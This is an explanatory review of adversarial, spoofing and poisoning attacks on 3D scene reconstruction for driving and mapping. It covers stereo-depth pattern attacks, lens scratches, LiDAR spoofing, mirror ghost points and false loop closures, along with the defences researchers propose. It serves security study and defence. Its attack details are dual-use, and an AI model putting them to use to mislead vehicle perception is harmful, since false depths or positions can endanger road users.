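# Adversarial and poisoning attacks on neural 3D scene reconstruction for driving and mapping

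## How sensor data becomes a 3D model of a road

Scene reconstruction means building a 3D model of a place from sensor recordings. Map makers reconstruct roads to produce the detailed maps that many automated vehicles rely on. Developers of driving software turn recorded drives into scenes for simulators, and some vehicles build a small model of the road around them as they move. Older methods compute shape using geometry alone. Newer methods represent the scene with a neural network, or with millions of adjustable numbers that software fits to photographs in the same way it would train a neural network.

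The newer methods produce very realistic pictures, but they also follow their input closely, which creates a security problem. Someone who controls part of the data, the finished scene file, or the weights of a pretrained network (its learned numbers) may be able to move a road edge, delete a sign, or put an obstacle in an empty lane. Whether such a change appears in the finished model depends on the processing steps between the tampering and the final result.

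### One drive, from sensor to map

Suppose a car drives down a city street for fifteen seconds with several cameras and a LiDAR (a laser distance scanner) on its roof. *Neural Rendering for Autonomous Driving* (Lindström, 2026), a thesis on simulators built from road data, puts a typical scene at 10 to 20 seconds, in which the car may cover more than 500 metres.

The cameras record colour, and the LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and must reach the surface and return, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the surface is 30 metres away. The sensor detects no echo from some pulses, because a mirror-like surface deflects them or the echo is too weak. A satellite receiver and an inertial unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes) provide a rough estimate of the car's path.

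To turn this data into a 3D model, software must first work out where each camera was and which way it pointed when it took each picture. This position and orientation is called the camera pose, and the standard way to recover it is structure-from-motion (SfM). An SfM program picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a sign, and finds the same points in other images. If the corner appears in nine images, the nine lines of sight to it should meet at one place in space. The program adjusts all the poses and points together until the lines meet as nearly as possible. This produces the camera poses and a sparse point cloud, which is a set of 3D points with no surfaces between them. On a vehicle, LiDAR adds many more points, and a simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) system can estimate the vehicle's path and the map together during the drive.

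Errors at this stage carry into later stages, even without an attack. Lindström gives the example of rolling shutter. Most car cameras read an image row by row, and a side-facing camera can travel tens of centimetres between the first row and the last. A spinning LiDAR takes roughly a tenth of a second per turn, during which a car at motorway speed moves several metres. Software that assigns one pose to a whole image or sweep produces blurred renderings and wrong geometry, with the worst errors on thin objects such as poles.

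Once the camera poses are known, software can build a dense 3D model in two ways. It can fit a new model to that one street over many rounds of trial and correction, or it can feed a few images to a pretrained network that outputs the scene in a single pass.

Map makers want an HD map, a detailed map of road edges, lanes, crossings and signs. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also lists the type, colour and width of lane boundaries, lane centrelines, road markings, poles and traffic lights among the contents of an HD map. It is a vector map, made of curves and labelled points, with no images. OpenDRIVE, a common format, records the position of map elements as a distance from the road's centreline, so an error in that line presumably displaces everything measured from it. People in the industry usually ask for an accuracy of 10 to 20 centimetres,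 although Wijaya and colleagues know of no official document that specifies this figure.

One scheme sorts map contents by how fast they change. Cars and pedestrians sit in a layer that changes within seconds, roadworks in one that changes over hours, and lanes and traffic signs in a "permanent static" layer that changes daily or more slowly. A false lane could stay in the permanent static layer for some time. Survey vehicles with expensive equipment gather most of the data, but there are too few of them to keep up with changes to the roads. Map makers therefore also collect observations from ordinary cars, merge them in the cloud, and send updates back to the fleet. Online map construction predicts the local lanes from the vehicle's own sensors as it drives, without a stored map.

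Reconstruction also produces stored 3D maps and simulator scenes. A vehicle can use a stored map, made of points, Gaussians or a neural network, to find its own position. *Neural Radiance Field in Autonomous Driving* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that guess the camera's pose, render what the camera should see from there, and correct the guess until the rendering matches the real image. If the stored map is wrong, the corrected pose can be wrong too. A simulator scene separates the static street from the moving cars, so developers can send a recorded car down a different path and test how the driving software reacts.

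### How a radiance field becomes a picture

Much of the recent work goes back to the neural radiance field, or NeRF, which Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, introduced. A NeRF is a neural network fitted to one scene. Its input is a point in space and a viewing direction; its output is a colour c and a density σ, which works roughly like the thickness of fog at that point. To compute one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel and asks the network for colour and density at a series of points along the way. If two neighbouring points lie a distance δ apart, the stretch between them has an opacity

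α = 1 − exp(−σδ),

which is 0 in empty air and close to 1 inside a wall. The colour of the pixel is then a sum over the points, counted from the camera outwards:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁).

A pixel's colour is the sum of contributions from the points along its ray. Each point contributes its colour multiplied by its opacity and by its transmittance, which is the share of light that gets past everything in front of it. Almost everything an attacker can do to a rendered scene works by changing this sum.

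To train the network, the program renders pixels from the camera positions and orientations of the real photographs. It then adjusts the network by gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the rendered and real colours, called the photometric loss. This loss compares only images, so it does not directly measure whether the reconstructed street has the right shape.

Requiring one scene to account for all the photographs pushes the network towards a sensible shape. This agreement between several images and a single 3D scene is called multi-view consistency. Mildenhall and colleagues built some of this consistency into the design by letting density depend only on position, which prevents a wall from being solid when seen from the left and absent when seen from the right. Colour can also depend on viewing direction, because real surfaces have reflections, so a sign can be red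 from one viewpoint and grey from another without any change of shape.

### Scenes made of Gaussians

A NeRF is slow because every pixel needs many calls to the network. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced 3DGS, which replaces the network with a long list of soft coloured ellipsoids, or Gaussians. Fitting took 35 to 45 minutes, compared with 48 hours on the same scenes for Mip-NeRF 360, then the best NeRF for image quality, and the finished scenes rendered in real time. The test scenes were rooms, gardens and single large objects such as a truck. None were recorded from a moving car, but Lindström and others have since adapted the method to roads.

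Each Gaussian has a centre in 3D space, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity o, and a set of coefficients that give its colour as a function of viewing direction. That makes 59 numbers in the usual configuration, 48 of them for colour. Scenes in the original tests held between one and five million Gaussians. To render an image, the program projects every Gaussian onto the image plane, where it becomes a soft elliptical blot, sorts the blots by distance and adds them up with the same sum as before. The opacity of a Gaussian at a pixel p is

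α = o · exp(−½ (p − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (p − m)),

where m is the centre of the blot and S is a matrix describing its shape. At the centre α equals o, and it fades towards the edge.

The loss again compares rendered and real images. 80 per cent of it is the average absolute colour difference, and 20 per cent is a term for differences in local structure. Fitting starts with one Gaussian at each of the sparse points that structure-from-motion produces. A false point therefore starts as a false Gaussian, though fitting can still move or remove it.

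Suppose a false Gaussian of opacity 0.8 lies between the camera and a fully opaque road sign. At its centre, the false Gaussian has a weight of 0.8 and lets through 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 of the light, so the sign's contribution to the pixel falls from 100 to 20 per cent. If the sign has a red value of 0.9 and the false Gaussian 0.4, the pixel's red value is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. A second, identical false Gaussian would reduce the sign's contribution to 4 per cent. A single Gaussian's effect weakens away from its centre. At one standard deviation, α is about 0.49, so the sign keeps about half of its contribution.

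A false Gaussian that hides an object in the rendered image also weakens the correction that object gets during fitting. Rogge, Schuster and Stricker (2026), in *Counting Contributions, Not Views*, write out the gradient that moves a Gaussian and show that the Gaussian's weight in the pixel multiplies every term. In the example, the false Gaussian in front cuts the sign's visibility to a fifth and, other things being equal, cuts the correction from that view to a fifth as well. After six such Gaussians in a row, the transmittance is below one in ten thousand. The standard renderer stops at that point, so anything farther back gets no correction from that pixel. Other photographs, taken from the side, may still show the sign clearly, so much depends on whether such photographs exist and whether the attacker has altered them too.

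### How the number of Gaussians grows and shrinks

The initial points are far too few to make a good picture, so the program adds Gaussians during training, a process called densification. Every 100 steps, it checks how strongly the loss pulls each Gaussian across the image, averaged over the views. A strong pull suggests that the region lacks detail. The program then clones the Gaussian if it is small, or replaces it with two if it is large, each with the original size divided by 1.6.

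The program removes Gaussians mainly by opacity. By default, according to Rogge and colleagues, it deletes any Gaussian whose opacity is under 0.005 and resets all opacities to about 0.01 every 3,000 steps. Useful Gaussians quickly regain their opacity. "Floaters", stray blobs in empty space that contribute little to any picture, stay faint and are deleted. This is a reasonable way to clean up a model built from untampered data, but it tests only whether a Gaussian helps reproduce the training images. If someone has painted an object into those images, there is no obvious reason the reset would remove the Gaussians that depict it, because they help reproduce the images too.

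The averaging also goes wrong when a Gaussian is completely hidden behind others, because the default rules still count it as observed. It has no gradient in those views, so its average falls and the program adds too little detail around it. Rogge and colleagues measured the resulting loss of detail in large apartments, where walls hide most of the scene from any one spot. Parked lorries, a row of trees or a false obstacle could plausibly cause the same loss on a street, but the study didn't test roads or attacks.

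The default rules set no limit on the number of Gaussians in a scene. *Revising Densification in Gaussian Splatting* (2024) points out that the number can grow abnormally until memory runs out. Some later methods cap the number. The lack of a limit is an inconvenience in ordinary use, but it also means that the content of the photographs determines how much memory and time the fitting takes, and those photographs may come from someone other than the person paying for the computer.

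### Networks that skip the fitting

Forty minutes per street is too long for a moving vehicle and expensive for a company with thousands of recordings. One-pass networks, which papers usually call feed-forward or generalizable, avoid this delay. They are trained once on a large collection of scenes, and can then turn a few images of a new place directly into a 3D scene. Lindström judges that those made for driving do not yet consistently match per-scene fitting in image quality, though the gap is narrowing.

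A common design for such a network estimates depth by comparing views. An encoder first turns each image into a grid of feature vectors, which are short lists of numbers describing what each patch looks like. For each pixel in the first image, the network then tests a list of candidate depths. Each candidate places the pixel at a definite point in space, and the camera poses determine where that point would appear in the second image. The network compares the feature vectors at the two locations, which should generally match only at the right depth, where both cameras see the same part of the scene. The best-matching depth, or a weighted average of the depths that match well, sets the position of a Gaussian, and further layers predict its size, colour and opacity. Other designs predict a 3D coordinate for every pixel directly and compare the views implicitly in the network's internal layers.

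A small error in matching a feature between two images can cause a large error in the 3D model, and the effect grows with the object's distance. If two parallel cameras are one metre apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign Z metres away appears shifted between their images by 1,000/Z pixels, which is 50 pixels at 20 metres and 20 pixels at 50 metres. If something makes the measured shift ten pixels too small, the model places the near sign at 25 metres instead of 20, and the far one at 100 metres instead of 50.

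A plain one-pass network also doesn't check the scene it outputs against the photographs. Per-scene fitting renders its result and compares it with the photographs thousands of times, so a wrong depth that conflicts with other views has some chance of being corrected. Lindström mentions hybrids that use the network's output as the starting point for a short fit, which would restore some of this checking.

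### What a low image error leaves open

A model can reproduce every photograph almost perfectly and still get the street's geometry wrong. Kerbl and colleagues note that 3DGS will inevitably misplace some geometry because the projection from 3D to 2D is ambiguous. For example, a Gaussian twice as large and twice as far away looks the same in a single image. Only a second viewpoint can tell the two apart, and a car provides poor ones because it moves along a line with its cameras facing mostly forward. An object straight ahead stays at nearly the same pixel and only grows larger as the car approaches. Most captures in the original NeRF and 3DGS tests circle an object, which constrains its shape far better.

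The usual image-quality score, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), can also miss serious local errors. It converts the mean squared colour error over all pixels into decibels, with higher values being better. Suppose a rendering of 1920 × 1080 pixels is perfect except for a sign of 40 × 40 pixels, where every pixel is off by half the full brightness range. The sign covers less than a thousandth of the image, so the PSNR is still about 37 decibels. That is well above the averages of 23 to 29 decibels that Kerbl and colleagues report for fully fitted real scenes.

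Lindström shows the same thing with a real street scene and an object detector, again with no attacker involved. In one rendering with a PSNR of 28.5 decibels, blur around a pedestrian caused the detector to miss the person. The original photograph with a uniform colour shift scored worse, at 24.6 decibels, but the detector found everyone. Test images are also a limited check because they normally come from the same drive as the training images. An error that is consistent along the recorded path will pass, and may only show when the simulator or the vehicle leaves that path. LiDAR distances are a better check on shape wherever there are returns, provided that nobody has tampered with them.

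### Where an attacker can get in

The pipeline has six places at which an outsider, or a dishonest insider, could interfere.

| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Roadside | Access to the street, but to no computer | The appearance or shape of real things that passing sensors record |
| Sensor | Equipment close to the vehicle, or control of its software | The images, distances or positions that one vehicle measures |
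| Uploaded images | A contributing vehicle or account, or access to the image store | The training images, and through them the poses, sparse points and fitted scene |
| Scene file | Write access to the finished model | The position, colour and opacity of any Gaussian, directly |
| Network weights | A victim who adopts the attacker's network, or influence over its training | Potentially every scene that the network later produces |
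| Map server | Access to the server or to its update channel | Lanes, signs and other entries for all vehicles that receive the map |

These positions differ in difficulty, in the constraints an attack must satisfy, and in how many vehicles it can reach. An object placed at the roadside is physically present, so it looks consistent from every camera and multi-view consistency offers no protection. An object painted into one uploaded photograph is inconsistent with the neighbouring photographs, and the attacker has to overcome that. An attacker who edits the scene file doesn't have to satisfy the photometric loss. Access to the map server is probably the hardest to obtain, and it lets an attacker reach the most vehicles at once.

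Research covers these positions unevenly. *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) divides the 3DGS pipeline into images, structure-from-motion output, the fitting process and the finished Gaussians. It collects attacks that enter at the images, the sparse points and the finished model. All of these attacks are digital. The 37 scenes come from general collections of handheld, indoor, outdoor and architectural captures, not from driving datasets. The benchmark starts with stored images, so it does not cover attacks at the roadside or the sensor.

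The vocabulary comes from the security of machine learning in general, and some of it needs care when the model is a single scene. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often small, that somebody has chosen to make a model's output wrong. Typically the attacker looks for a change δ to an image x that does the most damage while no pixel moves by more than a fixed amount ε. (NeRFs also serve attackers as a tool for designing adversarial objects that hide nearby cars from detectors, as in Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, which is a different matter from attacking a reconstruction.)

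An attacker poisons a scene or model by altering the data from which it is fitted, so that the result is wrong. The victim then does the fitting, with settings the attacker may not know. For a one-pass network, perturbation happens when the network is in use, and poisoning happens during its training. For a NeRF or a 3DGS scene the two overlap, because the photographs of the street are both the input and the training data, so a slightly altered photograph is both a perturbation and a poison. Bui-Huynh and colleagues use the term "poisoning" more broadly, for any unauthorised change to the learned scene, including hidden watermarks in finished files. "Tampering" better describes direct edits to a finished file, because they involve no training data.

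A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a model that occurs only when a chosen trigger is present. In a network, the trigger might be a pattern in the input image. In a model of a single scene, it can be a camera position from which a false object is visible, while the scene looks normal from every other position. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless it happens to include the trigger.

A white-box attacker knows the parameters of the victim's model, while a black-box attacker has to work without them, either by probing the model from outside or by developing the attack on a substitute model, from which it may not transfer. This distinction suits pretrained networks best. A 3DGS scene has no parameters before fitting begins, and the fitting software is public, so an attacker who has the photographs can run the whole process independently. The attacker still can't be sure how closely the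 victim's settings, poses and other photographs will match those used in the trial run.

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves the stated aim. Aims and success thresholds differ between papers. The aim may be a false object that shows up clearly from one viewpoint in one paper, and a lane boundary displaced by some number of metres in another, so a 90 per cent success rate in the first can't be compared with a rate in the second.

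## False distances and false positions at the sensors

An attacker at the roadside, without access to any computer, can still corrupt a reconstruction through the two quantities from which it starts: the distance to each surface (depth) and the position and orientation of the sensor (pose). A vehicle measures a point p relative to itself. If R is the vehicle's estimated rotation and t its estimated position, the map places that point at

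x = Rp + t.

A false depth changes p, which usually moves only one object, while a false pose changes R and t, which moves everything the sensor recorded at that moment.

### Distance from two cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, a distance B apart. Let f be the focal length in pixels. A point Z metres ahead of the left lens and X metres to its right appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the left image. The right lens sits B metres further to the right, so the same point appears f(X − B)/Z pixels from the centre of the right image. The difference between these two positions, the disparity d, equals fB/Z, and therefore

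Z = fB/d.

If f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 metres, fB is 84. A disparity of 8.4 pixels then means a distance of 10 metres, and half that disparity means 20 metres.

To find the disparity, the software compares a small area around a pixel in the left image with areas along the same row of the right image. It computes a matching cost C(x, d) for each candidate shift d at pixel x and looks for the lowest. A repeating pattern spoils this search. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then, as *DepthVanish* (2025) puts it in a formula,

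C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for every whole number n. Suppose that stripes on a surface 10 metres away repeat every 4.2 pixels in the image. Shifts of 4.2, 8.4 and 12.6 pixels then fit about equally well, and they correspond to distances of 20, 10 and 6.7 metres. Nothing in the stripes themselves marks the middle answer as the true one, so tiny differences between the two images decide the result.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) exploited this ambiguity with an attack that needs no machine learning. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample a scene into pixels and correct for calibration, which can affect the match the software picks. With simple repeating patterns, they could finely control how far away real obstacles appeared. They tested two classical matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three neural networks (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch),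 a model that combines stereo with LiDAR (SGM-DDC) and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a physical driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The vehicle's software placed part of that car closer than it was, and half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular automated-driving framework. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. To project the pattern, the attacker needs a clear view of the surface, and the victim must rely on stereo depth. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the error can also occur without an attacker,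 since ordinary fences have stripes too.

Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence that uses the similarity scores of candidate matches to detect and suppress false depths. For classical algorithms, this is a software change that detects repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches. For neural networks, the team modified the models. They tested the defence in simulation and with a real vehicle at the University of Florida's test site.

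Repetition alone doesn't always work. In a test in *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simply repeated pattern stood 7 metres from the camera, and its estimated distance was 7.1 metres. Neural stereo matchers have some means of resolving the ambiguity. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) divides them into four stages: extracting features, computing the costs of all candidate matches, combining those costs, and choosing a disparity. The combining stage draws on neighbouring pixels, so it can presumably use the clear matches at the edges of a striped patch, where the pattern stops, to correct the estimates in the middle. The same paper found that existing patch attacks transfer poorly between stereo networks with different designs, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can't rely on producing the false distances that Bhupathiraju and colleagues achieved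 with the ZED2.

Corrupting a map is also harder than triggering emergency braking, because one bad moment can trigger braking, while a map maker combines views from many positions. Suppose the matcher settles on half the true disparity throughout an approach. A surface 20 metres ahead then appears at 40 metres, and when it is 10 metres ahead, it appears at 20. In the map, the false surface moves from 20 metres behind the real one to 10 metres behind it. A stationary object wouldn't move, so software that compares the two moments can detect the conflict. A NeRF or 3DGS scene fitted only to photographs doesn't use the stereo camera's depth, so the false depth matters only where a pipeline uses measured depth as extra training data. One-pass networks that test a list of candidate depths could plausibly make the same wrong match, since they search in a similar way.

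Bright light can also produce a wrong match. *DoubleStar* (2021) showed that a stereo program can match one light source in the left image with a different one in the right image. The program then treats the two as a single object and reports a false obstacle close to the camera.

### A car that blends into its background

An attacker who edits stored images can change the left and right images separately, but one who prints a pattern can't, because both lenses of a stereo camera see the same physical surface from slightly different positions. According to *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025), earlier patch attacks on stereo depth ignored this constraint and lost their effect in realistic 3D scenes.

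Zhao and colleagues covered an entire car with a computed texture meant to make a stereo network give each part of the car the depth of the background beside it. Previous attacks tried to push a car's apparent depth towards infinity, which leaves a car-shaped outline in the depth image. To compute the texture, the program renders the textured car into both stereo images, runs the stereo network, and changes the texture to reduce the difference in depth between the car and its surroundings. It treats the upper and lower parts of the car separately because the lower part borders on nearby road and the upper part on more distant background.

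The researchers trained the texture on KITTI, a public set of stereo road recordings, and compared results on five stereo networks. They scored the mismatch between car and background, which was 0.57 to 0.79 for an ordinary car, 0.41 to 0.61 with two earlier patch designs, and 0.06 to 0.08 with the full texture. They also tested the texture in real stereo recordings, and report that a full driving system using the depth estimates missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. The attacker needs access to the stereo network, or a similar one, to compute the texture, and has to cover the whole vehicle with it.

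### Distance from one camera

A single image provides no disparity, so a network that estimates depth from it relies on learned cues such as shading, outlines and the point where an object meets the ground. Some reconstruction methods use these estimates to guide the shape of a scene when they have too few views.

He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) attack these cues through the camera itself in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*. A small scratch on the lens or its cover has little visible effect until a bright, compact light shines through it, such as a headlight or the sun's reflection on a car. The scratch then scatters the light into a streak near the target, and the network treats the streak as part of the scene. In digital tests on nuScenes, a public dataset of road recordings, the depth networks placed vehicles up to 32 per cent closer or 36 per cent farther away. At those extremes, a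 car at 20 metres would be placed at 13.6 or 27.2 metres. Physical experiments with scratched acrylic and glass covers also produced errors well above the normal variation.

The attacker needs time alone with the camera, and each scratched lens affects only one vehicle. The effect also depends on a suitable light source and on targets that appear in roughly the same part of the image as those used to design the scratch. He et al. tried generic image enhancement against the attack, and they argue that defenders have to inspect the optics as well as the scene. A survey vehicle would be a worthwhile target, because one scratched lens could affect every street it records. The streak follows the light source, though, so it would often be inconsistent across images of the same place taken from different positions.

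Printed patterns have caused larger errors in single-camera depth estimates. According to He and colleagues, patches by Cheng and colleagues caused mean errors of more than 6 metres in real driving video, and full-vehicle textures by Zheng and colleagues caused errors of more than 10 metres.

Projecting light onto an object can corrupt its estimated depth without altering the object itself. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, tested this in a one-twelfth-scale model of a room, not on roads. They projected a pattern onto a piece of furniture, photographed it, checked the depth estimate and used the result to choose the next patterns. This black-box search needs only the network's output. Half of a gas stove and nearly all of a sofa disappeared from the depth image. Against Depth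 Anything v2, a more recent network, a locker's remaining presence fell to 0.31, where 1 means fully present and 0 means gone.

That search allowed up to 54,000 trials, each projected onto a stationary object and photographed. A pattern designed entirely in simulation worked much less well when projected onto the real object, so an attacker can't easily skip the physical trials. The projector can only brighten a surface, the pattern is plainly visible, and the researchers tested no defence.

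### Position from laser scans

A vehicle with LiDAR can estimate its own movement by lining up each new scan with the previous ones or with a stored map. This is called scan matching. In its simplest form, the program pairs each point pᵢ of the new scan with the nearest point qᵢ of the old one, and looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Rpᵢ + t − qᵢ‖².

The program then pairs the points again from the improved position, and repeats this until the position barely changes. Most programs ignore pairs whose points are too far apart, because such points probably don't belong to the same surface. The program adds up many of these small movements to get the vehicle's path, so an error in one carries over to every later position.

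The surroundings determine how well two scans fix the car's position. A wall straight ahead fixes how far the car has driven. Long, smooth walls on either side fix its sideways position but barely constrain its forward movement, because the scans still line up if one slides along the walls. The program finds each correction δ by solving Hδ = b, where H adds up the constraints from all the points and b adds up the mismatches. This divides the mismatch in each direction by the strength of the constraint there, so the same mismatch moves the estimate ten times as far in a direction where H is ten times weaker.

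In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker fires laser light at the sensor, making it record false points or miss real ones. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) looked for places where this would disturb scan matching most. A single spoofer can affect a horizontal angle of about 80 degrees. If the points that fix the vehicle's position are spread all around it, those outside this angle keep the estimate correct, but if they cluster in one direction, as they often do in open areas, the spoofer can affect nearly all of them.

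The researchers attacked a ground vehicle outdoors and ran three localisation algorithms on its data. KISS-ICP and A-LOAM match each scan against recent ones, while hdl_localization uses a stored map. Removing real points caused errors of at least 4.2 metres with all three algorithms, more than the width of a typical lane. Injecting a false wall caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. Injection had been the stronger attack in simulation, but the real equipment could place false points in only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 scanning layers. The researchers cite 0.29 metres as the error that is enough to take a car to the lane line on a local road, and 0.74 metres on a motorway.

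These results depended on favourable conditions. The attacker knew the route, the spoofer had to be within 50 metres and in view of the sensor, and the vehicle relied on LiDAR alone. The researchers also limited the sensor's range to 50 metres so that the course would contain both strong and weak places. In simulations, spoofers at random positions caused mean errors of about 1 metre, compared with 11 to 14 metres at carefully chosen positions. The researchers set a threshold on their vulnerability score above which they consider a place dangerous, but KISS-ICP drifted by 7.7 metres under simulated injection in places that scored just below it. They suggest using sensors that recognise their own pulses and adding an inertial unit as countermeasures, but they tested neither.

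### The inertial check

The same group's next attack, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), works in streets and buildings with plenty of features. It shapes the false points to pull the position estimate in a consistent direction, and moves them between scans by little enough that the matching program still accepts them. The small wrong corrections then add up, whereas a fixed false wall produces irregular corrections that the program mostly absorbs.

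In simulated attacks on a public campus dataset, a trial counted as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. The average success rate over three algorithms rose from 22.8 per cent with a fixed false wall to 87.2 per cent. In a physical experiment indoors, the rate was close to 100 per cent for all three. That rate comes from running the software 100 times on each recorded dataset with different random starting values, not from 100 separate physical attacks. The attacker has to know the LiDAR's scan pattern. The researchers expect the attack to be less effective against newer sensors that vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a signature.

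Two of the three algorithms, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, already combine LiDAR with an inertial unit. The earlier study had suggested this combination as a possible protection, but it wasn't enough here. An inertial unit helps more if the software keeps its estimate separate from the LiDAR's. The group's defence, ISD-SLAM, does this by calculating the vehicle's movement from inertial sensors, which laser light can't affect, and comparing the direction and speed with those from scan matching. If the two disagree too much, it discards the LiDAR position and continues with the inertial one. After the attack, it restarts SLAM from the last estimated position.

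In simulation, 96 per cent of the defence's alarms were correct, and it detected 97 per cent of the attacked cases. It also kept the position error from growing sharply. However, inertial estimates drift, so the defence can rely on them for only a limited time. *D-SLAMSpoof* also acknowledges that the detector's settings are difficult to choose for a route that nobody has examined beforehand.

### A mirror beside the path

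Some modern LiDARs mark their pulses and reject any light without the right signature. Light reflected by a mirror passes this check because it is the sensor's own. The LiDAR calculates positions as if each pulse travelled in a straight line. If a mirror deflects a pulse onto a wall 10 metres in front of the mirror, the sensor records a wall 10 metres behind the mirror.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, used a moving mirror to create such ghost points. They tested the attack outdoors on an electric wheelchair carrying a Hesai AT128, a recent automotive LiDAR with pulse signatures. The table gives the position errors, in metres, from the group's outdoor tests. The two studies used different sensors, courses and error measures, so the rows cannot be used to rank the attacks.

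| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization | FAST-LIO2 | GLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SLAMSpoof*, points removed | 8.4 | 6.1 | 4.2 | – | – |
| *SLAMSpoof*, points injected | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | – | – |
| *MirrorDrift* | 6.0 | – | – | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The ghost points caused almost all of the error. In simulation, a mirror that only blocked the view left errors of 0.13 to 0.24 metres, about the same as with no mirror, while the reflections alone caused errors of 2.2 to 3.3 metres. The effect weakened as the mirror moved away from the path, and beyond 3 metres careful placement lost most of its advantage. The attack is therefore more plausible on a narrow lane or a delivery robot's route than on a wide road. The attacker must also know the route. Outdoors, the researchers had to move the mirror by hand because wind disturbed their motorised device.

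They tested no countermeasure, but they recommend using more than one LiDAR or adding sensors that reflections affect less, such as satellite receivers and wheel sensors. Existing programs that remove mirror reflections from scans generally assume that the mirror stays still.

### False loop closures and lost tracks

Because movement errors accumulate, a SLAM program also looks for places the vehicle has visited before. When it recognises one, it adds the condition that the vehicle's current and earlier positions there must agree, and adjusts the whole path between them. This step, called loop closure, normally reduces drift. In a false loop closure, the program mistakes the current place for a different one the vehicle visited earlier, and bends the path to join the two.

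A false match might place the end of a 200-metre drive, measured in 100 steps of 2 metres, 10 metres too far along the road. If the program gives the match the same weight as each step, the least-squares solution lengthens every step by 10/101 metres, or about 10 centimetres. Each step still looks reasonable, but positions along the street shift by a growing amount, reaching 9.9 metres at the end. A program that checks matches against the measured movement would reject one that conflicts this strongly, but it is more likely to accept the match if it gives the steps less weight.

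Camera systems usually find loops through visual place recognition, which compares the current image with stored images and takes the position of the most similar one. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack on ORB-SLAM, a widely used camera SLAM program. A patch with a very busy texture, placed in the scene or added digitally, made different places look alike, and the resulting false loop closures distorted the program's map. The defence proposed in that work gives each robot a collection of attacked images so that it can reject similar ones, which presumably helps only against patches already in the collection.

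Malone and colleagues' own attacks are digital. They altered the lists of numbers that describe each image in recordings from an office and a university campus, and in some attacks they copied values from other stored images. They mainly studied how good an attack detector would have to be. A detector that caught 75 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 25 per cent of clean images roughly halved the robot's mean position error along its route. The robot could also change its speed to reduce the chance of further attacks. This result sets a target for detectors, but the researchers did not build one that meets it and instead simulated detection with random draws at the chosen rates.

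Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, disrupted camera SLAM at an earlier step, where a neural network picks the points to follow from one image to the next. They used an ordinary image classifier to compute small changes to indoor recordings, without using the SLAM network's parameters. In one sequence, moderate changes made the program lose its position in 76 per cent of the frames. In another, recorded around a desk with many distinct objects, the program never lost its position at any strength they tried. The attacker has to alter the images between the camera and the SLAM program, so access to the roadside is not enough. Lost tracking is easier to notice than a false loop closure, because the program records that it has no position.

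### From a false pose to a false map

In the equation x = Rp + t, an error in t moves every point by the same amount, while an error in R moves distant points farther than near ones. If the heading is wrong by an angle θ, a point at distance r moves by 2r sin(θ/2). A 1-degree error therefore moves a point 50 metres away by about 0.87 metres, and the displacement reaches the 10 to 20 centimetre accuracy limit usually required of an HD map at only about 6 to 11 metres. The simulated attacks in *MirrorDrift* caused maximum heading errors of 6.5 to 9.7 degrees, which would move a point 50 metres away by 5.7 to 8.5 metres.

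A sudden position error makes the scans before and after it disagree, and a wall may appear twice in the map. A gradual error is harder to see because neighbouring scans still fit together. It is also hard to see in a NeRF or 3DGS scene, because the photometric loss does not change if all the cameras and the whole scene move together, so a street in the wrong place can still reproduce every photograph perfectly. A false LiDAR path matters when the reconstruction takes its camera poses from the vehicle's estimated path, but it has no effect on poses that structure-from-motion recovers from the photographs alone.

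Comparing a reconstruction with satellite positions can reveal that a whole street has drifted, and similar cross-checks apply to poisoned reconstructions generally. But attackers can falsify satellite positions too. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) explain in *SoK*, a survey of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, that satellite receivers are vulnerable because GPS signals lack authentication, and they cite an attack that worked from 40 metres away. To defeat the comparison, however, an attacker would have to give both sensors the same false path.

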